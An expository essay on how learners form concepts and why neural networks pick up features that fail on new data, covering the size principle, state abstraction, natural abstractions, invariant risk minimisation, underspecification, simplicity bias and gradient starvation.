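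When researchers group the digits 0 to 9 by how similar people judge them to be, they find groups that share a mathematical property and runs of consecutive numbers. Tenenbaum built his list of candidate concepts by analogy with these groups. His full model accounted for 91% of the variation in people's ratings, compared with 74% for a version without the size principle and 47% for one that always chose the smallest concept on the list. This is good evidence that people weigh up candidate concepts in roughly this way, although the sample was small and the model had two adjustable parameters. But because human judgements went into choosing the candidates, the result is no evidence that those candidates are the right ones.

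Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths later argued that the Bayesian model unifies Shepard's account with Amos Tversky's rival account, in which similarity depends on shared and unshared features. Poth (2022), in *Refining the Bayesian Approach to Unifying Generalisation*, replies that the model should complement, rather than replace, explanations based on similarity. The number game supports her view, since similarity judgements supplied the list that the Bayesian calculation started from.

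The size principle also applies to words. In another of Tenenbaum's experiments, people saw photographs with captions such as "Here is a blicket" and picked out other blickets. After one example, they were unsure how far the word extended. After three dalmatians, they took it to mean dalmatians, and after three different kinds of dog, they took it to mean dogs.

For photographs of cows, the same reasoning can wrongly favour "cow on grass" over "cow". Suppose one cow in five stands on something other than grass, and a learner sees twenty cows, all of them on grass. The likelihood of "cow on grass" is then (1/0.8)²⁰, or about 87, times that of "cow". After a hundred such pictures the ratio is about five billion to one, which few priors could outweigh. Favouring "cow on grass" would be right if the photographer had picked the pictures at random from everything that counts as a cow. But people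 photograph cows where cows are easy to find, which is why the pictures show no cows on beaches. The size principle doesn't apply if the examples aren't a random sample of the concept, and the learner can't usually tell from the pictures how they were collected.

### Concepts as tools for getting rewards

In these examples, the learner only has to predict whether a word or a consequence applies. Many learners also have to act, which may require different concepts. Kaj Sotala argues in an essay from the series *Concept Safety* (2019) that concepts are "cognitive tools that are used for getting rewards".

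The argument borrows the distinction between reward and value from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. The reward of a situation is what the agent receives there. Its value also includes the rewards the agent can expect to reach from there, usually discounted for delay. For a hungry person, a corridor that leads to a kitchen has no reward but has high value. If several situations each lead to the same reward in one step, we should expect the agent to group them under one concept, even if they look different.

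Sotala's example is a DeepMind network that matched or exceeded human performance on 29 of 49 Atari video games. When the researchers mapped the network's representations of different moments in Space Invaders, moments with similar values were close together, including some that looked different on the screen. Moments that looked alike but had different values were further apart. Sotala describes this as a primitive space of concepts.

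The map is weaker evidence than it seems, because DeepMind had trained the network to estimate values, so we would expect it to represent moments of equal value similarly. A reader of the essay doubted that the network had any concept of a ship, a shield or an invader, and asked whether it could adapt if the ship had to fire downwards from the top of the screen, as a human player quickly would. A grouping that worked for only one layout of one game would hardly count as a concept.

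The tool view is more convincing when people have to revise a concept. Before aeroplanes, it hardly mattered how far upwards a landowner's property extended. Once people could fly, they had to decide whether a pilot needed permission from every landowner below. Sotala guesses that they reasoned from the consequences. A plane that flies high enough does the owner no harm, and flying would be nearly impossible if every owner had to agree. Nobody could have found the answer by examining the land. Sotala accepts that people form some concepts automatically and others out of curiosity, so not every concept comes from a reward in the ordinary sense.

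### Which differences can an agent ignore?

In simple models, we can say exactly when a set of concepts is good enough for an agent. One such model is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the reward for each action and the probabilities of moving to each next state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A state abstraction sorts the states into groups, and the agent treats all states in a group as the same.

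Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, describe five kinds of abstraction, which they had set out in an earlier paper of 2006. The kinds differ in what the states in a group must have in common:

- the model: each action gives the same reward and the same chances of moving to each group
- the value of each action under every policy
- the value of each action if the agent acts optimally afterwards
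- the best action and its value
- the best action alone

*A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates a theorem that any grouping that meets one of these conditions also meets the ones below it. The lower conditions therefore allow an agent to ignore more. If the agent plans with a grouping that preserves at least the best action and its value, it will still find an optimal policy for the original problem.

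Grouping states only by their best action can lead an agent to choose badly. Suppose an agent can walk to either of two rooms, and the best action in both is to open a chest. The chest in the left room holds ten coins and the one in the right room holds two, but the right room is slightly nearer. If we group states by best action, the two rooms become one state. The routes then differ only in length, so the agent goes right and gets two coins instead of ten.

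Walsh and colleagues illustrate the differences with an agent on a grid. Each state has a colour and a counter as well as two grid coordinates, and one of the actions changes the colour but incurs a penalty that depends on the current colour. This action is never worth taking, but an agent that preserves the value of every action has to keep track of colour, because colour affects how bad the action is. If the agent preserves only the best action and its value, the two coordinates are enough. If it preserves the best action but not its value, it keeps only one coordinate, and planning with that gives a worse policy.

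Whether a concept is useful depends on the reward, as the four birds from the ugly duckling theorem show. Suppose birds of the four kinds arrive one at a time and equally often, and a farmer can catch each one or let it go. One customer makes pillows and wants white feathers. Another owns a deep pond and wants long-necked birds that can reach the weeds at the bottom. Letting a bird go pays nothing, and catching one that the customer doesn't want costs the farmer a coin.

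| Bird | Coins for catching it: pillow maker | Coins for catching it: pond owner |
|---|---|---|
| Swan (white, long-necked) | 1 | 1 |
| Farm duck (white, short-necked) | 1 | −1 |
| Goose (brown, long-necked) | −1 | 1 |
| Wild duck (brown, short-necked) | −1 | −1 |

If the customer is the pillow maker, the farmer can group the birds by colour and lose nothing. He catches the white ones and earns half a coin per bird on average, the most anyone could earn. This grouping even preserves the model, because both birds in a group are worth the same and his choice doesn't affect which bird comes next. If the customer is the pond owner, each colour group contains one bird worth catching and one that isn't. Catching every bird in a group earns zero on average, so a farmer who distinguishes only colours earns nothing. Grouping the birds by neck length would earn him half a coin per bird.

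Logically, no grouping of the birds is better than any other, but a reward makes some groupings more useful than others. The useful ones don't have to be those that seem natural to us. If a zoo wanted only swans and wild ducks, "matched" would be the right concept.

A farmer who serves both customers has to tell all four kinds apart. In general, more goals require finer distinctions. Walsh and colleagues propose that an agent solve a sample of tasks, keep every variable that mattered in any of them, and ignore the rest in later tasks of the same type. The sample has to be large, and a rare task may still depend on a variable the agent has dropped. *State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* similarly develops abstractions with guarantees that cover a distribution of tasks.

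Exact groupings are also hard to find outside examples like these. Where no two situations are exactly alike, a strict test of equivalence groups none of them together. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) therefore studies groupings of states that are only nearly equivalent. Classifying cows is closer to this case, but approximate grouping requires deciding which losses are small enough to accept.

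### Is a concept correct only relative to a goal?

If rewards decide which grouping is correct, the pillow maker and the pond owner have different correct concepts, and neither can criticise the other's. This is a serious objection to saying that a network uses the wrong features. A network that identifies cows by the grass fails at our goal, which includes recognising cows on beaches, but it is doing what its training rewarded.

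A pragmatist can accept this and still distinguish good concepts from bad ones. Once the goal is fixed, the facts determine which concepts serve it, and a farmer who sorts birds by colour for the pond owner will soon notice his mistake. A learner faces a harder problem because it has to choose its concepts before the new cases arrive. Grue shows that past success alone doesn't make a concept right.

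The philosophers Igor Douven and Peter Gärdenfors look for standards that apply whatever the learner's goals are. In *What Are Natural Concepts? A Design Perspective* (2020), they treat concepts as regions in a similarity space much like Shepard's, and propose that the natural ones are those of a well-designed system. Such a system should be easy to learn, with few enough concepts to remember but enough to be informative. Typical members of a concept should resemble its other members and differ clearly from typical members of other concepts. These are sensible requirements for any creature with a limited memory. But Douven and Gärdenfors take the similarity space as given, and a creature with other senses would start from a different space and might arrive at different concepts.

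### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, bases his reply more on how the world is, suggesting that many goals require the same summaries. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, as LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction* presents it, the information about a system that matters far away from it is usually much simpler than the system, so many different kinds of mind will learn approximately the same high-level concepts. In *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth adds that science could not work as it does unless such summaries were often available.

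Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan's *Natural Abstractions* (2023), the best-known critique of the idea, illustrates it with a mouse running from a cat. The mouse needs to know the cat's position and direction, but not how each hair on the cat moves, because noise quickly washes out any effect the hairs might have on the mouse. An animal with almost any other interest in the cat would need the same information, as long as it kept its distance. A flea on the cat's back needs to know about the hairs, so the argument works only for learners that are affected by the same things.

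Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, make part of the hypothesis precise. A latent variable is one that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be observations of different parts of the world. A latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: given Λ, the parts carry no further information about each other, so P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × … × P(Xₙ | Λ).
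- Redundancy: any one part is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = … = fₙ(Xₙ) for some functions f₁, …, fₙ.

The bias of a die satisfies mediation for a series of rolls, because someone who knows the bias learns nothing about the next roll from the last one. It doesn't satisfy redundancy, since a single roll can't reveal the bias. The colour of a bicycle comes close to satisfying redundancy for small patches of a photograph of it, because almost any patch shows the colour. But the patches also share the lighting, so colour alone may not satisfy mediation. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium satisfies both for well-separated chunks of the gas. Each chunk has the same temperature, and someone who knows the temperature learns nothing about one chunk from the details of another. Most interesting cases satisfy the conditions only approximately, and the theorems allow for this.

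Wentworth and Lorell use the conditions to prove when two learners can translate each other's concepts. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two chunks of gas but explain them with different latent variables. Alice's variable is temperature. Bob's must satisfy mediation but need not satisfy redundancy. Either chunk alone reveals the temperature, so temperature is information that the chunks share. Because Bob's variable satisfies mediation, it accounts for all the information they share, so it determines the temperature even if Bob has no concept of temperature.

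Conversely, only natural latents have a guaranteed translation under these assumptions. Bob could use the complete state of either chunk as his latent variable, because each accounts for everything the two chunks share. Alice can therefore be certain of a translation only if her variable can be determined from each chunk alone, which is the redundancy condition.

No goals appear in the proof, so it answers the objection where its assumptions hold. One assumption is that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide the world into parts, and Watanabe's theorem showed how much can depend on such a choice. A natural latent also doesn't always exist, or may contain no information. The colour and neck length of the farmer's birds are unrelated, so there is no shared information for a latent to capture, and his two customers do need different concepts. Real animals are more promising because their properties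 cluster, as in Boyd's theory, which makes each part of a cow some evidence of the others. "Cow" is probably a fair approximation to a natural latent over those parts.

Even then, a translation may exist without Bob having the concept. The complete state of a chunk of gas determines its temperature, but someone who had only the molecules' positions and speeds might never think to calculate it. Jenner and colleagues had already complained that Wentworth's earlier results concerned the information in an abstraction and not how a mind encodes it. They separated the claim that many minds learn similar abstractions from the claim that redundant information is the right mathematical description of them, and argued that important parts of the theory lacked support. Wentworth largely agreed about the lack of support. He had assumed that the constraints linking distant parts of a system would be simple,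 and later accepted that this is arguably false in general. The 2025 theorem fills some of the gap, but whether real learners converge on similar abstractions is still an empirical question. Jenner and colleagues found the evidence from neural networks mixed, because different networks shared many features but some features appeared in only one. The more recent Platonic representation hypothesis is a related claim about the representations of large networks.

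Convergence on the same concepts would not rule out shortcuts either. In a photograph of a cow in a pasture, the head and the legs both indicate "cow", and the patches of ground on either side of the animal both indicate "grass". Both concepts are plausible natural latents, over different parts of the picture. A network could have learned both, as people have, and still use the grass to decide when to answer "cow".

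## Why can a feature that predicts well in training fail on new data?

In some datasets, grass predicts the label "cow" more reliably than the animal's shape does. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) presents a small dataset with this problem, simple enough to calculate in advance how each prediction rule will perform.

### Coloured digits

Coloured MNIST consists of pictures of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues gave the digits 0 to 4 one label ("low" here) and the digits 5 to 9 another ("high"). They then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a digit's shape agrees with its label 75% of the time. Finally, they coloured pictures labelled "high" red and those labelled "low" green, with an error rate that varied by environment. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test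 environment.

| Rule | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the colour | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| Follow the shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Across the two training environments, predicting the label from colour gives 85% accuracy, and predicting it from shape gives 75%. Combining them doesn't improve on colour alone, because colour is more likely to be right whenever the two disagree. More pictures from the same environments wouldn't help either, because colour really does predict the label that well in those environments. Networks also tend to favour simple features, but a network would rely on colour here even without that tendency.

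Standard training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average error over all the training data. An ERM network scored 87.4% in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment, where guessing would have scored 50%. The training score is above 85% probably because the network memorised some of the flipped labels. The same kind of network could learn shape, since it scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% in the test when the digits were grey.

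Shape was the better feature only because of how colour related to the label in the test environment. If colour had agreed with the label 95% of the time there, following colour would have scored 95% and following shape would still have scored 75%. The training data would have been identical, so the network could not have determined from them which feature to prefer.

The choice also depends on how we weigh the environments. If a fraction q of future pictures come from the reversed environment and the rest resemble the training data, colour's average accuracy is (85 − 75q)%, which is better than shape's 75% if q is below about 13%. Arjovsky and colleagues use a stricter standard: the error in the worst environment from a large set that includes hypothetical ones. Shape is better by that standard if the set contains any environment where colour agrees with the label less than 75% of the time.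 A hospital might reasonably prefer the stricter standard, since the patients in the one place where a rule fails bear all of its errors, while the average may be enough for someone sorting holiday photographs.

### The invariance principle

Comparing the two training environments can help us protect against the worst case, because colour is 80% reliable in one and 90% in the other, while shape is equally reliable in both. Researchers usually shuffle data from different sources together before training, which removes this information.

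Arjovsky and colleagues propose to keep the environments separate and look for a representation on which the same classifier is the best one in every environment. For the usual loss functions, this means that the expected label given the representation must not depend on the environment. If Φ(X) is the representation of an input X, Y is the label, and e and e′ are two environments, then

E[Yᵉ | Φ(Xᵉ) = h] = E[Yᵉ′ | Φ(Xᵉ′) = h]

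for every value h that occurs in both.

We can check this for the coloured digits, assuming that "low" and "high" are equally common. If Φ keeps only the shape, a 7 has a 75% chance of being "high" in both training environments. If Φ keeps only the colour, a red digit has an 80% chance of being "high" in the first and a 90% chance in the second. If it keeps both, a red 7 has a 92% chance in the first and a 96% chance in the second. The chances are the same in both environments only if Φ keeps just the shape or discards the picture altogether, which gives 50% everywhere. The method therefore has to require accuracy as well as invariance.

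Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) combines the two demands. Let Rᵉ be the average loss in environment e, and let w be the classifier that turns the representation into an answer. IRM chooses Φ and w to

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ), subject to w minimising Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) in every training environment e.

This is hard to solve, because each constraint contains an optimisation problem of its own. The practical version, IRMv1, lets Φ produce the prediction itself and replaces the constraints with a penalty:

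minimise Σₑ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ‖∇w Rᵉ(w · Φ)‖²], with the gradient taken at w = 1.

The dummy number w scales the confidence of all the predictions. If a different level of confidence would improve predictions in some environment, the gradient there isn't zero, which adds a penalty to the loss. The constant λ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose a network follows colour, with its confidence set to fit the pooled data. It gives a red digit log-odds of ln(0.85/0.15), or about 1.73, in favour of "high". The best value would be ln 4, about 1.39, in the first environment and ln 9, about 2.20, in the second. The network is therefore overconfident in the first and underconfident in the second, and incurs a penalty in both. A network that follows shape incurs no penalty if it gives log-odds of ln 3, about 1.10, because that value is best in both environments.

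On the coloured digits, IRM scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test. Its test score was much higher than ERM's 17.1%, but lower than the 73.0% scored by the network that saw only grey digits.

Under this principle, colour would have been the invariant feature instead of shape if the reliability of shape had varied between environments and that of colour had not. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) includes experiments with this reversal and reports that one of the failures of IRMv1 is clearest in them.

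### Does invariance find the right features in practice?

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a model in which every input has some invariant features and some environmental features, whose relation to the label varies between environments. It assumes unlimited data from each environment, so small samples can't explain any failure. In the linear case, IRM is guaranteed to isolate the invariant features only if there are more training environments than environmental features. With fewer environments, some mixture of environmental features satisfies IRM's invariance condition and lowers the training error.

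Suppose that grass is evidence for "cow" with strength 1 in one country and strength 3 in another, while fences have strength 3 in the first country and strength 1 in the second. Neither feature passes the test. But if both are equally noisy, a feature that adds them has strength 4 in both countries, so it passes. It would fail if we added pictures from a third country where grass and fences each have strength 1, because the sum would have strength 2 there. Two environmental features therefore require three environments. Photographs probably have thousands of features that vary from place to place, and few datasets have thousands of labelled environments.

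Arjovsky and colleagues also proved a result for linear models that requires many environments, though two were often enough in their experiments. They had no guarantee for non-linear networks. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that the non-linear case is worse by constructing a predictor that uses only invariant features on nearly every training input, but uses all features on inputs that look unfamiliar. Its penalty shrinks exponentially as the number of environmental features grows. In an environment far enough from the training ones, it gives the same answers as an ERM predictor on nearly all inputs. If the environmental correlations also reverse strongly enough there, it is almost always wrong.

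This proves that the IRM objective can barely distinguish a bad predictor from a good one, but not that training would arrive at the bad one. On the coloured digits, it evidently didn't. That success may be fragile, however. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) reports that IRM did no better than ERM on an adapted version of the task with two colours for each label, even with the original code.

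Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, ran a much larger comparison. Lopez-Paz and Gulrajani were both among the inventors of IRM, so they had no obvious reason to want it to fail. They trained 45,900 networks with nine methods on seven image datasets, each time holding out one environment for testing. They paid particular attention to how researchers choose settings such as the penalty λ, and compared three ways of doing so:

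| Basis for choosing the settings | ERM, coloured digits | IRM, coloured digits | ERM, all seven datasets | IRM, all seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on spare data from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Accuracy on each training environment when the others supply the training data | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Accuracy on data from the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

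The figures for the coloured digits are averages over the three choices of held-out environment, so they aren't comparable with the earlier scores. IRM has a large advantage on this dataset only in the table's last row, where the researcher has already consulted the test environment. A researcher who instead chooses λ by accuracy in the original two training environments will choose a setting that lets the network follow colour, because following colour gives 85% accuracy there and following shape gives 75%.

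On the more realistic datasets, IRM made little difference. On the wildlife photographs that Beery and colleagues used, ERM scored 47.2% and IRM 47.9% when settings were chosen on the training environments. None of the eight alternatives beat ERM's average over all the datasets by more than one point, however the settings were chosen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that their ERM networks did well because they were larger than those in earlier work and trained on pictures with random crops and colour changes. They don't rule out that some method could do better. In most of their datasets, the style of the pictures changes between environments while the relation between picture and label stays the same, so these datasets are only a weak test of whether a method can cope when that relation reverses. The results do show that a method that solves the coloured digits may not help with wildlife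 photographs.

### Models that tie in training

The colour rule is more accurate than the shape rule in training, so selecting rules by training accuracy picks the one that will fail. In the stars and moons example, shape and location predict equally well in training, so accuracy gives no reason to choose either. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, argue that researchers have paid too much attention to failures where the wrong rule is more accurate in training, and too little to failures where the rules tie.

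They call the first kind structural. One example is a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. If the doctors knew things that the photographs didn't show, the most accurate rule on the training data had to use the ink. In use, the network would see lesions that no doctor had marked yet.

The second kind of failure comes from underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on new data from the training distribution. Something arbitrary, such as the network's random initial weights, then determines which model we get.

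D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a standard epidemic model. Let β be the rate at which infected people transmit the disease and D the average number of days they remain infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so this difference can be estimated from early case numbers, but β and D can't be estimated separately. For example, β = 0.7 and D = 2 fit the early data as well as β = 0.25 and D = 20, because both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. But about 5% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case, and about 48% in the second.

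The same thing happens with real data. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict the pressure inside a person's eye from genetic variants. People tend to inherit certain variants together, so a model can use any variant from such a cluster and be about equally accurate. Each of the 1,000 models used a different selection. They all did about equally well on British participants in a large health study, but their performance varied widely on the non-British participants. A model's rank in the first group was only weakly correlated with its rank in the second (0.135).

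D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. The copies' accuracy on new pictures from the same source was 75.9%, give or take about a tenth of a percentage point, yet the researchers report that the copies differed substantially in how they coped with changed conditions. This suggests that the training data alone does not determine which shortcuts a network learns.

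Underspecification is in one way the more hopeful explanation. A network that ignores colour loses ten points of training accuracy on the coloured digits, but when several rules fit the training data equally well, a network can use the intended one without losing training accuracy, provided that someone tests for it. D'Amour and colleagues recommend "stress tests", such as measuring accuracy separately for different groups of patients or changing one property of an input to see whether the answer changes. These tests only cover properties that someone has thought to check.

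### What one set of conditions can't reveal

Collecting more data can distinguish between some features that predict equally well in training, but not all. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) consider a learner that sees inputs from only one range, the training window, and has no second environment for comparison. Two processes may be nearly identical inside the window but diverge outside it.

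Let ε be the typical (root-mean-square) difference between the two processes inside the window, n the number of examples and σ the standard deviation of the noise. Aguilar and colleagues prove that for any test of which process produced the data, there is at least one of the two that the test identifies correctly with a probability of at most

Φ(√n · ε / 2σ),

where Φ is now the cumulative normal distribution. If ε is 0.01, σ is 0.2 and there are 100 examples, the limit is 60%, little better than tossing a coin. With 10,000 examples it rises to over 99%, and the theorem no longer says anything interesting. For "green" and "grue", though, ε is exactly zero before t, so the limit stays at 50% for any n.

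In the simplest experiment, a network learned sin x from values of x between −π and π, where a certain polynomial is within about 1% of the sine. Between π and 3π, its predictions were off by 156% on average. An identical network given sin x and cos x as inputs instead of x was off by only 0.3% there. Both networks had an error of 0.3% between −π and π, so their scores in that range did not distinguish the good features from the bad one.

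This is a weaker demonstration than the theorem suggests. Because the data had no noise, they did in principle distinguish the sine from the polynomial, as Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge. Also, giving a network sin x as an input when it has to learn sin x more or less gives it the answer.

Aguilar and colleagues' experiment with tissue samples is closer to a real problem. They trained a network to distinguish tumours from normal tissue in images from three hospitals, and measured how often it gave a random tumour image a higher score than a random normal one. It did so 99.8% of the time at those hospitals, but 75.4% of the time at a new hospital where the staff stained their samples differently. When the researchers first converted every image to a common stain, using a physical model of how dyes absorb light, the figure at the new hospital rose to 98.4%. A random change of colours of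 the same mathematical form made the figure worse. But simply standardising the colours in each image, without any physics, did just as well, at 98.7%. Good performance at the new hospital evidently depended on removing the differences in colour, and more than one representation could do that.

A model with the correct features may still generalise badly. According to Kepler's third law, the logarithm of a planet's orbital period is a linear function of the logarithms of its distance from its star and of the star's mass. Aguilar and colleagues gave these two logarithms to several models, trained them on planets close to their stars, and tested them on planets further out. A linear regression was off by 3.8%. A neural network with the same inputs was off by 60.9%, because nothing in its design made it extend the linear relationship beyond the training data.

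In a controlled study with artificial data, the inputs are d angles and the target repeats with every full turn, so the correct features are the sines and cosines of the angles. Good predictions outside the training window required these features, a model able to express how the angles interact, and roughly 4ᵈ examples, which is 256 for four angles and about 65,000 for eight. With four angles, supplying the correct features for only some of them gave larger errors (0.50 to 0.60) than supplying the raw angles (0.35). Sines and cosines with a frequency 10% too low gave a slightly smaller training error than the correct features (0.004 compared with 0.008), but their error outside the window was about thirty times larger.

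Aguilar and colleagues conclude that correct features are necessary for generalising but not sufficient. The second claim is well supported, but the first is weaker than it sounds, because they count features as correct only relative to a type of model. A model with sines and cosines built in would need no special features to learn a sine. So "necessary" means that the model must get the knowledge from somewhere, whether from the features, its design or its earlier training.

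### Are causal features the right ones?

Causation is a popular candidate for this extra knowledge. Arjovsky and colleagues state that a predictor is invariant across all environments if and only if it uses only the direct causes of the label, and that such a predictor has the smallest worst-case error. If so, the right features for generalising would be the causal ones.

Here, "all environments" includes every environment that could result from changing the variables other than the label, however drastically, as long as the label still depends on its causes in the same way. Since everything except the link from causes to label may change without limit, only the causes are, unsurprisingly, safe to use.

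A version of their own example shows what this safety costs. Let X₁ be a cause of Y, and X₂ an effect of Y:

- Y = X₁ + noise with variance 10
- X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

The best prediction of Y from X₁ alone has a mean squared error of 10. The best prediction from both variables has an error of 10/11, or about 0.9. If somebody sets X₂ to a million, the second predictor becomes useless and the first is unaffected. But in every environment where X₂ keeps its usual relationship to Y, the causal predictor, which uses only X₁, has eleven times the error of the other.

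Many medical problems are like this, because symptoms are effects of a disease. Pneumonia causes the shadow seen on an X-ray, so a network restricted to causes would have to ignore the X-ray and use the patient's age and exposure to infection instead. But the shadow is a good feature because, unlike the metal token, it follows from the disease in much the same way at every hospital. A useful feature can be either a cause or an effect of what the network predicts, as long as the relation between them is stable.

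For photographs, it isn't clear whether the label causes the pixels or the pixels cause the label. *Invariant Risk Minimization* ends with a dialogue in which two fictional students disagree about this. One reports the view that a writer's intention to write a 7 causes the pixels, so the label comes first. The other replies that the labels in a dataset come from people who looked at the pictures, so the pixels cause the label. Both descriptions are true of a photograph of a cow, since the animal causes the outline in the picture and the outline causes somebody to type "cow". Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that in their model, the data look the same whether the label causes the invariant features or the features cause the label, so a learner that has only the data can't tell which is the case and doesn't need to know.

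The experimental support for causal methods comes largely from researchers testing their own methods. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) compares methods on four datasets from WILDS, a collection of tasks in which conditions change as they do in real use. Most earlier methods did about as well as ERM, while the paper's own causal method improved on it in almost every dataset. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that a method based on causal structure was competitive on average, but beat every rival when each was scored on its worst environment. We would expect this if causal assumptions help only in bad environments.

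## Why do networks favour some predictive features, and can that be changed?

Methods based on invariance or causation try to steer training away from features that will later stop being predictive. Ordinary training doesn't do this, and the resulting networks systematically favour some predictive features more than the training data justify. Researchers have studied this bias mostly on artificial datasets where they know which features are present.

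The most familiar of these is Waterbirds, which Sagawa and colleagues made in 2019 by combining photographs of birds with photographs of places. The task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds. Of the 4,795 training pictures, 4,555 (95%) show a bird against a matching background, such as a waterbird on water. The other 240 are mismatched, with 184 in one group and 56 in the other. A network that used only the background would classify 95% of pictures like these correctly but get every mismatched one wrong. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, which is the network's lowest accuracy on any of the four combinations of bird and background.

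*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) reports that a network with standard training scored 98.1% on average and 74.9% in the worst group. The background clearly had a large influence, even though the bird is a better guide to the label. But the network didn't rely on the background alone, because its worst-group accuracy would then have been zero.

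### Simplicity bias

One explanation is that training finds the simplest feature that works. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) made this claim testable in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* by defining a feature as simpler if the boundary a classifier needs to make the best use of it has fewer straight pieces. For example, a single cut between light and dark colours separates swans from all bears except polar bears. Shape separates them almost perfectly but requires a more complicated boundary.

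In Shah and colleagues' main experiment, each input was a list of 50 numbers, or features, any one of which was enough to predict the label perfectly. The first feature was simple, with one class below zero and the other above. The other 49 were more complex, with the two classes alternating in five bands along the number line, so a classifier needed four cuts to separate them. To test which features a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled the values of chosen features between examples. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks to guessing, while shuffling all the complex features together changed neither their accuracy nor their confidence. The networks could have learned the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy with them when the simple one was removed.

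The networks preferred the simple feature even when it was less accurate. In another dataset, the simple feature could predict only 95% of the labels, while each complex feature (now with seven bands) still predicted all of them. The networks again used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on new data. Their training accuracy was between 98% and 99.9%, so they probably memorised many of the examples that the simple feature could not classify. Unlike the networks that relied on colour in the coloured digits, these ignored a feature that was more accurate on the training data as well as on new data. Neither combining several networks nor training them on deliberately altered inputs made them use the complex features.

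Shah and colleagues got a similar result with images. They placed a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or truck, so that either half was enough to predict the label. Four standard image networks used only the digit, though one of them could separate the photographs with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs to learn from.

It is less clear how far this explains mistakes on ordinary photographs, where no one has listed the features or counted the cuts each one requires. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier demonstrations used semi-synthetic data because features are easier to define there, and offer a rigorous definition for networks with a single hidden layer. Shah and colleagues' explanation of shortcuts also depends on the hypothesis that spurious features tend to be simple. Some are, but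 so are many core features, and people often credit the same bias with making networks generalise well. The bias can also do harm without a shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that it can hurt one group of examples simply because the model finds that group more complex, even if the data are balanced.

### Gradient starvation

Simplicity bias describes which features networks prefer, but not why they fail to learn the others afterwards. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) traces this failure to cross-entropy, the loss function that most classifiers use. The term "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which described frequent features slowing the learning of rarer ones.

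With two classes, the network gives each training example a score. Let m be the margin, meaning the size of the score if it favours the correct label and minus that size if it favours the wrong one. The loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and the example's influence on the weights is proportional to 1/(1 + eᵐ), which we can call its error signal. Starvation then happens as follows:

1. At the start m is about zero for every example, so every error signal is about 0.5, and all the predictive features in an example begin to gain weight.
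2. The feature that gains weight fastest soon raises the margin without much help from the others.
3. The larger margin shrinks the error signal. At a margin of 4.6, it is only 0.01.
4. The slower features depended on the same error signal, so they almost stop developing.

A model with one weight per feature shows the size of the effect. Suppose two features always agree with the label, but one has size 3 in the input and the other has size 1. The larger feature's weight grows three times as fast and is multiplied by an input three times as large, so that feature contributes nine tenths of the margin. If the weights start at zero, the margin m after training for time t satisfies m + eᵐ = 1 + kt, where k is 3² + 1² = 10. At t = 10 the margin is 4.57, of which the smaller feature contributes 0.46. With only the smaller feature, k would be 1 and the margin would be 2.18 at the same time. The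 larger feature therefore reduces the smaller one's contribution by almost 80%. If the two features later point to different labels, the model predicts the larger feature's label with over 97% confidence.

Pezeshki and colleagues define starvation more generally, saying that one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens in very wide networks when two features of unequal strength appear in some of the same examples. The proof relies on an approximation in which the network's output is linear in its weights, but their experiments use ordinary networks.

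Pezeshki and colleagues also discuss a thought experiment about a network that learns chess from a book in which a red arrow marks the best move in each position. Once the network has learned to follow the arrows, its error is zero, so nothing pushes it to learn chess, although every page contains the information it would need. They argue that the harm comes from not also learning chess, rather than from learning to follow the arrows.

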